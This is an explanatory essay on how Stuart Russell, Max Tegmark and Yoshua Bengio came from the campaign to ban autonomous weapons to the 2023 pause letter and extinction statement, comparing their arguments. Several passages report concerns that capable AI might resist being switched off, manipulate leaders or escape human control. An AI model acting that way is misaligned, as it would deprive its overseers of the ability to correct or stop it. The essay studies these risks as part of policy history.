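# From the campaign against autonomous weapons to the 2023 warnings about AI: the people and their arguments

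## What the weapons campaign and the 2023 statements asked for

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. During the 2010s human rights and disarmament groups, supported by many AI researchers, campaigned for an international ban on such weapons, which they often called "killer robots". In 2023 some of the same researchers signed public warnings about a much broader technology, general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task and includes the large language models behind chatbots. These researchers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook; Max Tegmark, a physicist and machine learning researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded the Mila research institute in Montreal.

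Three short texts record what these researchers and their fellow signers wanted. The weapons letter of July 2015 called for a ban on certain autonomous weapons. The pause letter of March 2023 asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The extinction statement of May 2023, a single sentence, ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

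### Autonomous weapons and the 2015 letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) counts an armed quadcopter, a small four-rotor drone, as an autonomous weapon if it can search for and kill people who meet preset criteria. The letter excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because people make all the targeting decisions for them. Someone picks the missile's target before launch, and a pilot decides whether the drone fires. The person who launches the quadcopter knows what sort of people it will attack, but may not know which people, or where or when. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United Nations now uses nearly the same definition, which covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention.

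The letter's demand also depends on the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36 (2016), a British non-profit that scrutinises weapons and helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, coined the phrase and explained it to diplomats in a background paper, *Key elements of meaningful human control*. The paper starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts it, without really understanding the situation, is not really in control. It concludes that some human control is necessary and that it must be substantial. Article 36 uses "meaningful" to mark that threshold and deliberately leaves its exact level to negotiation.

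Article 36 did propose what the negotiators should look at:

- whether the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users;
- whether those users have accurate information about the aim of the attack, the weapon and the surroundings;
- whether a person exercises judgement in time for it to matter, and can still step in afterwards;
- whether someone is accountable for the result.

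Under this standard, a person must make the decision to attack with enough information and time to be responsible for it. In equally complex surroundings, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for a longer time is less predictable and less under its user's control. The group also applied the standard to each attack separately. The laws of war place duties on the people who plan or decide upon an attack, and on this reading a machine may not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

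The diplomats were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty meant to ban or restrict weapons that cause unjustifiable suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. In *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists five protocols on particular weapons, including a 1995 ban on blinding lasers that was adopted before anyone had used them. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

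The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, has pressed those states for a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the coalition, says the treaty would maintain meaningful human control over the use of force and prohibit weapons that operate without it. No such treaty exists yet. At a review conference in November 2026, the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate one, although the campaign counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating it. The conference instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to work out a text, and JURIST reports that states put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules. In ABC News's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*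 (2026), Tegmark complained that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year".

Tegmark spoke there as a founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks. FLI hosted the weapons letter and later wrote and published the pause letter. It also contributed to the debate over human control through a grant to Arizona State University that supported some of the thinking in Article 36's paper.

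The weapons letter came out on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. A copy kept by Stop Killer Robots (2015) shows 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from researchers in AI and robotics. Notable signatories include Russell, Tegmark and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The count on FLI's page has since passed 34,000.

For the letter's signers, the "key question" was whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one. They mentioned, but did not pursue, an older dispute over whether replacing soldiers with machines is good because it spares the owner's troops or bad because it makes going to war easier. They thought autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". If any major military power pushed ahead, they expected others to follow, and because the weapons need no costly or scarce raw materials, every significant military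 power could mass-produce them. The weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach the black market, where terrorists, dictators who want to control their populations, and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing could get them. The signers considered the weapons ideal for assassinations, destabilising nations, subduing populations, and selectively killing members of one ethnic group.

They also wrote that most AI researchers have no more interest in building AI weapons than most chemists have in building chemical weapons, and that they do not want others to tarnish the field and provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of AI's benefits.

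In the letter's last sentence, the signers called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The ban would not cover defensive systems or weapons over which people keep enough control. The signers did not ask to ban other military uses of AI, some of which they expected to make battlefields safer, especially for civilians. They set no end date for the ban and did not name the body that should enact it, but the precedents they cited were international agreements on chemical and biological weapons, space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers.

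### General-purpose AI and the two texts of 2023

All the harms in that list are cases of misuse, the usual term for harm done by people who use an AI system to achieve a harmful aim. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-backed review of the research, defines two more terms used in the debate about general-purpose AI. Misalignment is an AI's propensity to use its capabilities "in ways that conflict with human intentions or values". In a loss-of-control scenario, one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

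Misuse, misalignment and loss of control do not always occur together. A drone that kills exactly the people a warlord told it to kill is misused but not misaligned. If developers notice that a system is pursuing something they never intended and switch it off, the system was misaligned but they did not lose control of it. The *International AI Safety Report* separates "active" loss-of-control scenarios, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from "passive" ones, in which they do not. Active scenarios can begin with misuse, when someone designs or instructs a system to undermine control.

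The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the pause letter in March 2023. According to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Bengio and Russell, and the heads of several non-profits that work on AI. The other signers first learned of it when FLI asked them to sign. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* lists Bengio, Russell and Tegmark among the early signers. The letter eventually had 31,810 signers.

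The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) presents the dangers as four questions. Should people let machines flood their information channels with propaganda and untruth? Should they automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones"? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? Should they risk losing control of their civilisation? The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the successor to the 2025 review, puts such dangers in different categories: manipulation under malicious use, the loss of jobs under systemic risks, and loss of control under malfunctions. The letter attributes the urgency to a race among AI laboratories to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It does not mention weapons, but FLI's FAQ lists weaponisation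 among the present harms of AI and cites arms control for autonomous weapons as work FLI had supported.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments", FLI's open letter of March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released that month. One of the first things FLI had to explain was what "more powerful" meant. The letter said that the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly.

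Much would have carried on as before. The drafters said they did not want a pause on AI development in general, and the FAQ adds that systems already on the market could stay in use. The laboratories were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols with independent experts, under outside audit, so that any system that met them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Policymakers had a longer list of tasks, with no deadline:

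- new regulatory authorities for AI;
- oversight of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
- watermarks to tell real material from synthetic;
- a system of auditing and certification;
- liability for harm that AI causes;
- public money for technical safety research;
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption.

Bengio did not expect six months to be enough. "We have to start somewhere", he said at a press conference, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). He wanted countries to discuss the questions together, as they had with nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

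The *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May 2023, published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI through research, field-building and advocacy. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics, nuclear war and other risks to whole societies. The signers endorsed only that claim. A short preamble explains that the statement was meant to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts who took them seriously see how many others did.

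The sentence leaves open how AI might cause extinction, so a reader may have misuse in mind, or misalignment, or both. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is a little more specific. In it, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, distinguished "immediate" risks such as malicious use and misinformation from the risk that future AIs could threaten human existence, and asked for the same level of effort that the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. The signers did not endorse his remarks by signing the statement.

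Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release. It did not commit them to any particular step. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies whose training runs the pause letter of two months earlier was meant to stop.

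### The demands compared

| Text | Danger | Who should act | What should stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons letter, July 2015 | An arms race in cheap autonomous weapons, which then spread to terrorists, dictators and warlords | Not stated; the precedents are agreements between states | Offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | No end date |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Propaganda, loss of jobs, replacement by nonhuman minds, loss of control of civilisation | AI laboratories; governments if the laboratories fail to act quickly | Training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
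| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Human extinction from AI, by an unstated route | Not stated; the priority is "global" | Nothing specified | Not applicable |

The demands do not settle whether the 2023 statements were the weapons campaign on a larger scale, though that reading is natural because some of the same people supported all three texts. The answer depends on whether the same arguments supported all three. A person can sign two letters for the same reason or for different ones, and an argument about cheap armed drones may apply to a language model unchanged or may require premises that nobody needed in 2015.

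## How Russell, Tegmark and Bengio came to both causes

Russell, Tegmark and Bengio signed the weapons letter of 2015 and both of the 2023 texts, so it looks as if they carried their advocacy over from killer robots to general-purpose AI. "Carried over" could mean at least four things, though:

- the same people took part in both campaigns;
- the same organisation ran both;
- the same argument supported both;
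- work on weapons led someone to worry about AI in general.

The signatures prove that the same people supported both causes but very little else, since anyone can support two unrelated causes. The claim that one cause led to the other is the strongest of the four and the easiest to check, because it can be true only if the weapons work came first. The table compares the two causes. In it, "superintelligence" means AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

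| Date | Autonomous weapons | AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | | Russell and Peter Norvig end their new textbook with a section on what happens if AI succeeds |
| 2013 | Human Rights Watch asks Russell to support a ban | Russell now thinks superhuman AI may be humanity's most important question |
| 2014 | | Tegmark co-founds FLI; he and Russell co-write an article on superintelligence |
| January 2015 | | Russell drafts, FLI publishes and Bengio signs a letter on research into beneficial AI |
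| April to July 2015 | Russell addresses diplomats in Geneva; all three men sign the weapons letter | |
| 2017 to 2019 | Bengio campaigns for a ban; FLI helps to fund Russell's film *Slaughterbots* | Russell publishes *Human Compatible* |
| 2023 | Russell gives evidence on AI weapons to the House of Lords | All three men sign the pause letter and the extinction statement |

Russell and Tegmark did not start with autonomous weapons and then move on to the wider risks of AI. Bengio comes closer to that pattern, but weapons play almost no part in his own explanation of why he changed his mind.

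### Russell

About eighteen years before anyone recruited him to a weapons campaign, Russell asked what would happen if AI succeeded. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* recalls that the first edition of his textbook ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which pointed to good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. He told Quanta Magazine, in *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), that people in AI "weren't really thinking about that very much", probably because success was too far away. By the third edition, in 2010, some people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might turn out badly, but Russell says most of them were outside the field. By 2013 he believed the issue belonged in the mainstream and was "possibly the most important question facing humanity".

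In February of the same year, 2013, Russell received an email from Human Rights Watch asking him to support a new campaign against killer robots. He calls the email "puzzling" in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology. He was an obvious person to ask, because he already sat on the organisation's Northern California committee and had spent more than a decade on verification for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the 1996 agreement that prohibits all nuclear explosions. The biography published with his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017) describes this work as developing a global seismic monitoring system for the United Nations, which is a way to detect secret tests from the tremors they cause. So he had experience of arms control before he knew much about autonomous weapons. He replied that computer scientists might start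 with a professional code of conduct, with a rule such as "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans."

"By 2013" does not name a month, so the February email could have come before Russell had quite made up his mind about superhuman AI. But the email probably didn't decide the matter for him, because the textbook section was much older and his stated reason for worrying about superhuman AI did not involve weapons. He told Quanta in March 2015 that the most convincing argument was about value alignment: someone builds a system that is extremely good at pursuing a goal, "but the utility function isn't quite right", meaning that the goal as written down differs from what people want. He used an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into a junkyard of them, even though nobody intends any harm.

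His technical answer to the problem also dates from before his main work on weapons. *AI and Uncertainty* traces it to a winter evening in 2014 on the Paris Metro. Russell was on sabbatical and on his way to a choir rehearsal, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it struck him that AI should support moments like this one. Nobody could write such a moment down as an objective. He later explained the resulting design in an interview, Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*. He said a machine should treat its knowledge of what people want as incomplete and act accordingly. Russell compared the usual approach to telling a taxi driver to get to the airport without adding that he should not run over pedestrians on the way. A human driver understands this without being told, but a machine that takes the stated objective as complete would behave as if its passenger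 did not care about pedestrians.

One early argument against autonomous weapons resembles the concern about misalignment and is probably the most obvious link between the two causes. In its email, Human Rights Watch raised the possibility that a robot would shoot a child playing with a toy gun, which the robot's owner presumably never wanted. Russell, however, came to regard the emphasis on accidental targeting as "a strategic mistake". He based his case on the argument that weapons working as intended would give small groups of people a cheap means of mass killing.

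He first presented that case to governments in April 2015, when he addressed the CCW meeting in Geneva as an AI expert. His job was to explain what autonomy meant, say whether the weapons were feasible, and go through the arguments for and against them. He explained autonomy with a chess program. Its programmers do not choose its moves, and within a few moves it reaches positions that nobody has seen before, yet there is "no evil intent, no self-awareness" in it. He thought the campaigners overestimated how long the weapons would take to develop. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners were saying that countries could develop them within 20 to 30 years, whereas his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops".

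The talk made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but unpopular with the Americans and the British. Treaty supporters in the AI community concluded that presentations were not enough, and the weapons letter followed in July. The letter was Russell's idea, according to an NPR report carried by Boston's public broadcaster, GBH (2015). He told NPR that robots that track and kill people were "repulsive" and could provoke a backlash against AI research.

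### Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute

Tegmark co-founded FLI in 2014, and Scientific American described its purpose as considering "the dark side of artificial intelligence". That May, he published an article with Russell, the cosmologist Stephen Hawking and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Frank Wilczek. The film *Transcendence*, in which a character talks of machines surpassing people, was in cinemas, and the four scientists used it to argue that nobody should dismiss that idea as science fiction.

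In an article that The Independent titled *Stephen Hawking*, they set out the risks in chronological order. In the near term, militaries were considering weapons that could choose and eliminate their own targets, and the United Nations and Human Rights Watch had advocated a treaty against them. In the medium term, AI might bring great wealth and economic dislocation. Further ahead, machines of superhuman intelligence might repeatedly improve their own design, manipulate human leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. They compared the world's response to hearing from a superior alien civilisation that it would arrive in a few decades, and replying that it should call when it got here.

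The article mentions autonomous weapons in one sentence, as the near-term example in a warning about superintelligence. It treats the two as different kinds of danger. It says that AI's impact depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". A treaty that kept drones away from warlords would help with the first problem, but it would not help people who had built a machine that no one could control, however good their intentions.

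Hawking was the most famous of the article's authors, but he may not have written it. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2014) wrote on his blog that he would bet Tegmark had initiated and written it, because an earlier text by Tegmark on the same theme was so similar in content and style. This is an informed guess, but it is more certain how the authors knew each other. When the University of Cambridge (2014) announced the article, it said that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival. The article named four institutes that did serious research on the dangers of AI, including that centre and FLI, none of which was a disarmament group.

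The disarmament groups still noticed the article. Stop Killer Robots has an entry for it under its Huffington Post title, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*. The entry includes both the article's warning that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history and its mention of a weapons treaty.

The two groups met in person soon afterwards. From 2 to 4 January 2015, FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. According to CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, FLI organised it with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of both organisations, paid for it. The organisers invited Heather Roff, a member of one of the groups that had founded the weapons campaign, to speak about autonomous weapons.

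An open letter came out of the conference, and *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced it on FLI's website on 11 January. Russell had drafted it and signed first. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) also lists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun among the signers. The three would later share the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The letter's signers asked for more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", a modest request by the standards of 2023, and did not ask anyone to stop anything. The entrepreneur Elon Musk gave $10 million for such research within days, and about 300 research groups had applied for a share by the end of March.

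The document attached to the letter, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published under the same title, shows more clearly what the signers had in mind. Daniel Dewey was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The three listed autonomous weapons under short-term priorities, between the ethics of self-driving cars and privacy. They raised as open questions whether such weapons could comply with the laws of war, whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough for a ban and enforce it, and whether the weapons would become "the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists". Six months after the letter, two of the three were publicly calling for a ban.

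Under long-term priorities, they discussed machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Without claiming that such machines were likely, they argued that a more than negligible probability was enough to justify some research, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. To warn against confident predictions, they cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called atomic energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

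The phrase "meaningful human control" appears in both parts of the document, which makes it the best early evidence that one argument served both causes, but the two uses describe different problems. With weapons, the aim was to keep particular people in the chain of command responsible. With very capable AI, the worry was that a system given a task would have a reason to resist being switched off, since it cannot finish the task once it is off. A drone can be an autonomous weapon without being built to resist its owner.

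Stop Killer Robots, in *Artificial intelligence research call*, welcomed the January letter and was pleased that its research priorities included the campaign's concerns. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, wrote that Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, had announced the July weapons letter at a press conference in Buenos Aires and that FLI had helped to organise it. Tegmark was the contact for administrative questions about both letters. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), publicised the weapons letter and noted that two of the Centre's founders and several of its advisers had signed it.

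The same organisation promoted both causes, but it first published an open letter about AI in general, with a long list of eminent signers, and used the same method for weapons half a year later. The groups that had started the weapons campaign did not write or publish either of the 2023 texts.

Only the demand for a prohibition began with weapons. Russell and Tegmark asked for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2015, but didn't ask for even a temporary halt to any other kind of AI until 2023. The weapons letter may have got FLI used to demanding that people stop building something. A simpler explanation is that no general-purpose system seemed worth stopping in 2015, but one did in 2023.

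### Two causes at once

Russell and Tegmark pursued both causes at the same time. Russell made *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones murder politicians and students, with a film company and money from FLI. It premiered at the CCW meeting in November 2017. His TED biography from that year lists autonomous weapons and the long-term future of AI as his current concerns. In late 2019, the year Russell published *Human Compatible*, Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, including Russell, to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. The group considered banning only weapons below a minimum size, which would rule out swarms of small drones but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines and tanks.

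Russell also divided his 2021 Reith Lectures, an annual BBC series, between AI as a whole and its use in weapons. The first lecture, announced under the subtitle "The Biggest Event in Human History" (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2021, *Stuart Russell*), was about AI as a whole. He gave the second, on AI in warfare, in Manchester that November. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he founded at Berkeley, reported that he joined a panel on autonomous weapons after FLI released a second *Slaughterbots* film in December.

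Russell had a practical reason to keep the two causes apart. In his essay on the weapons campaign, he says journalists kept illustrating stories about autonomous weapons with the robots from the *Terminator* films. Readers concluded that the weapons were science fiction and, worse, that the danger was Skynet, the fictional network that becomes conscious and turns on humanity. He liked *Slaughterbots* partly because stills from it began to replace the Terminator pictures. In the Aventine interview, he complained that the major powers talked as if the only problem were weapons that "wake up one morning" and decide to take over the world, which he said programs do not do.

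A few minutes later in the same interview, Russell explained how people could lose control of superintelligent machines. He did not contradict himself, because the machines in his account pursue a wrong objective that people gave them, and do not wake up or hate anyone. But a diplomat who heard both parts might well have thought of Skynet again, so this would have been an odd way to run the weapons campaign if Russell had wanted it to introduce people to the risks of superintelligence.

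Russell was still working on both causes in 2023. On 31 May, the day after the extinction statement, CNN (2023) published an interview with him about ChatGPT and general-purpose AI. On 15 June he was the only witness at a House of Lords committee session on AI in weapons systems (UK Parliament, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He is now president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which arranged its second annual meeting for February 2026 in Paris. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he described a chief executive worried about a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster. According to Russell, bosses who tried to slow down would "just get replaced".

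In 2023 Tegmark called for a six-month pause. He now wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and strong public support for doing it. His Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for this in 2025, and more than 134,000 people have signed it. The institute also still campaigns against autonomous weapons. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations on these weapons to start that November.

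### Bengio

By his own account, Bengio did not think about either cause for most of his career, which began in 1986. His work was academic, and his systems were so far from human abilities that he did not consider how people might misuse them. He signed the research letter of January 2015, and Ecohustler's republished list of the weapons letter's signers also includes him. But he began to campaign only in 2017, against autonomous weapons.

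That August Bengio, a founder of the company Element AI, joined 115 other founders and experts, including Musk, in an open letter to the United Nations. The World Economic Forum, in *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017), quoted his warning that weapons could "hurt the further development of AI's good applications". In November he wrote to the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, with the law professor Ian Kerr, Hinton and two other AI researchers. Their letter, *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence* (Kerr, Bengio and colleagues, 2017), asked Canada to become the 20th country to support a ban and said that weapons that remove meaningful human control from killing were on "the wrong side of a clear moral line". BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio among Canadians signing global pledge against AI weaponry* reports that he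 later signed an international pledge stating that machines should not make decisions to take life for which other people, or nobody, would be culpable.

"I think we need to make it immoral to have killer robots", Bengio told MIT Technology Review in November 2018, in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Yoshua Bengio, a Grand Master of Modern AI, is Worried*. He accepted that some rogue country might build them anyway, but said that stigma would still help and that nothing stopped other countries from developing weapons that shoot down drones. Speaking of AI companies in the same interview, he called it dangerous to have "too much power concentrated in a few hands". In a January 2019 interview with *Nature*, published that April and reported by Common Dreams, he said that he was concerned about killer drones and about surveillance by authoritarian governments, and that "self-regulation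 is not going to work". The week the interview was published, he joined other researchers in asking Amazon to stop selling facial-recognition software to the police. All these concerns were about what powerful people would do with AI, not about a machine escaping control.

Bengio knew the other argument by then. He had read *Human Compatible* before its publication and given his opinion of it. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay he published on his website in August 2023, he says that the book made him more aware of a possible existential risk and that he understood Russell's reasoning about misalignment "intellectually". But he went on believing that AI research would turn out well with some adjustments, and he gives as examples regulations to avoid discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

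Bengio opposed killer robots while remaining calm about the rest of AI. He thought AI would be fine once certain problems were fixed, and a ban on these weapons was one of the fixes. His wider concern about AI did not grow out of his opposition to weapons.

He lists the reasons that he and many colleagues had for setting existential risk aside. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in their laboratories were too incompetent to feel threatening. Society would enjoy large benefits long before any danger arrived. Such a distant technology would probably work quite differently from current methods, so it was hard to design safety mechanisms in advance. All of these reasons are much weaker if human-level AI is close and people will build it with roughly the methods they already have.

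OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. TIME reported that Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to it, but he describes his initial response as ordinary professional scepticism. He looked for failures and found some. After a month or two he was more impressed than disappointed, because the program had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 was visibly better at what he calls "system 2" abilities, the slow, deliberate reasoning that he had been trying to give neural networks for years. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had probably achieved this with more computing power and more or better data, without changing the underlying design much. Bengio had also been working for over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. Considering both developments, he shortened his estimate for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

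Bengio went further with the help of an argument from Hinton, who reasoned that machines which merely matched the principles of human intelligence would soon surpass people, because computers can share what they have learned much faster. Human speech carries about 39 bits per second, while digital models can exchange knowledge many orders of magnitude faster. Bengio began reading more about AI safety and concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable".

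People are not always right about why they changed their minds, and Bengio warns his readers about this. His essay gives a second explanation besides the one about timelines. He says he had been "looking the other way" because it is painful to think that one's life's work may be destructive. If so, ChatGPT may have mattered less because it gave him new information than because it made an old argument impossible to ignore. It is hard to say how much each of these contributed. Neither explanation includes weapons as a cause.

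Bengio had made the same main point in an earlier text, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, which explained his signature on the pause letter soon after he gave it. Progress had accelerated unexpectedly, and he would probably not have signed such a letter a year before. The emphasis is different, however. The danger he considered likely was that people would use tools like GPT-4 with bad intentions or without understanding what they were doing. He also mentioned AI systems that might turn out harmful despite their programmers' objectives, but he called it "technically wrong" to think that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He feared the concentration of power in a few individuals, companies or countries, and he disagreed with much of what "long-termists", who give great weight to the distant future, had written about existential risk. His list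 of harms that AI was already doing included autonomous drones that can kill.

This sounds much like what Bengio said in 2018 and 2019. He feared what powerful or malicious people would do with AI, first with autonomous weapons and later with chatbots, so that argument carried over. The argument about losing control of the machines came to him separately, from Russell's draft. It had little effect on him for about four years, then became central to his thinking during 2023, when he no longer believed that there was plenty of time.

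Bengio has since shifted his work toward AI safety. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal that tries to design AI systems that are safe from the start. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*.

Hinton's case is similar, as far as the record goes. He signed the research letter of January 2015, wrote to Trudeau with Bengio in 2017, and said at the time that researchers should promote the good uses of AI "by supporting a ban on autonomous weapons systems". He did not sign the pause letter, but weeks later he left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and he then signed the extinction statement. Bengio told TIME that the two of them had reached much the same conclusion "without talking to each other", and each separately estimated that AI would outperform people at every task in 5 to 20 years. The campaign they had shared does not seem enough to explain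 this agreement, because LeCun, who won the Turing Award with them, had also signed both letters of 2015, and the same chatbots did not alarm him.

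## The argument that autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction

Russell's main argument against autonomous weapons assumes that they work as intended, each one finding and killing the kind of person its owner wants dead. The danger lies in how many the owner can launch. He calls cheap autonomous weapons scalable weapons of mass destruction because launching more of them kills more people without requiring more operators.

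### From one weapon to a million

Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, calls a system scalable if its owner can increase its impact just by having more of it. Kalashnikov rifles are not scalable. A million of them can kill a great many people, but only if a million soldiers carry them, and an army of that size needs more or less a whole country behind it. A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to acquire and program them. The weapons letter's phrase "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" describes how cheaply the weapons would spread. Russell's argument combines that low price with the ability of a few people to kill far more with these weapons than they could with rifles.

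The argument has four steps:

1. An autonomous weapon needs no operator once someone has launched it.
2. A weapon without a crew can be small and cheap, so a buyer can afford a great many.
3. One person, or a handful of people, could therefore launch enough weapons at once to kill a very large number of people.
4. A weapon that gives a few people this power is a weapon of mass destruction, and it belongs with biological and nuclear arms.

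Autonomous weapons have no operator by definition. Russell explained why this matters in an interview with Crowder (2017) of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He said that Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees, because its software repeats the same job and the company can always buy more hardware. Similarly, if a machine makes the decision to kill, "you can have as much death as you want". Russell added that an attacker with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, who were still more effective in 2017, and that only an attacker who wants tens of thousands of drones has to do without pilots. The argument therefore applies to very large numbers of weapons, and a single autonomous drone that kills one person is not a weapon of mass destruction.

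The claim that the weapons would be cheap and numerous is a forecast about engineering and markets. In a 2023 interview with Zeta Alpha, Russell said he had bought his children toy quadcopters in China for about $2.50 each, and that landmines sell for about $6. He thought autonomous weapons might cost about as much as landmines within a few years if countries pursued them. The weapons also wouldn't have to be very reliable. A self-driving car must almost never make a mistake, but a weapon that reaches its target half the time is extremely good by military standards.

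Russell's argument that many weapons could cause many deaths also assumes that defences would fail. He told Crowder that he knew of no effective countermeasure, although the US Defense Department had been looking for one for more than a decade. The Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, but he suspected it would be useless against a big swarm. He admitted that he knew nothing about classified work.

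The label is disputed. In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Russell finds it self-evident that if someone can type a command and kill a million people, whatever carries out the command is a weapon of mass destruction. But in a 2021 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms*, he acknowledged that he had met a lot of resistance. Many officials reserve the term for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, possibly because a wider definition would have legal consequences. Kallenborn, who studies unconventional weapons and terrorism, pointed out that American terrorism law uses the term far more loosely than the military does and includes ordinary explosives. Because definitions differ, it is more useful to ask whether swarms share the features that made governments give up other weapons.

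Russell prefers to compare autonomous weapons with biological weapons, because both would shift power from states to terrorists and criminal organisations. He also lists ways in which swarms might be worse than nuclear weapons. A swarm could select its victims by ethnicity, as the weapons letter had warned, and would leave no radioactive crater. The killing could also grow from ten people to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold. Russell's worry is about swarms that do exactly what their owners want. Kallenborn, who also classed swarms as weapons of mass destruction, worried as well that people would struggle to control a large one, since a drone that mistook a civilian for a soldier might pass the error on to thousands of others.

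### Why Russell did not argue from accidents

Human Rights Watch warned in a 2013 email that robots would endanger children with toy guns and would lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from killing civilians. Russell agreed with the organization's conclusion but not its reasons.

He told Zeta Alpha that the claim that robots could not distinguish civilians from combatants was "sort of an insult" to an AI researcher, and that his reaction was to bet that his field could solve the problem. An objection based on poor machine vision also gets weaker as machine vision improves, and a campaigner who relies on it has little argument left once machines can make the distinction better than soldiers. American and British diplomats were already arguing in Geneva that automatic target identification would make attacks more precise and so protect civilians.

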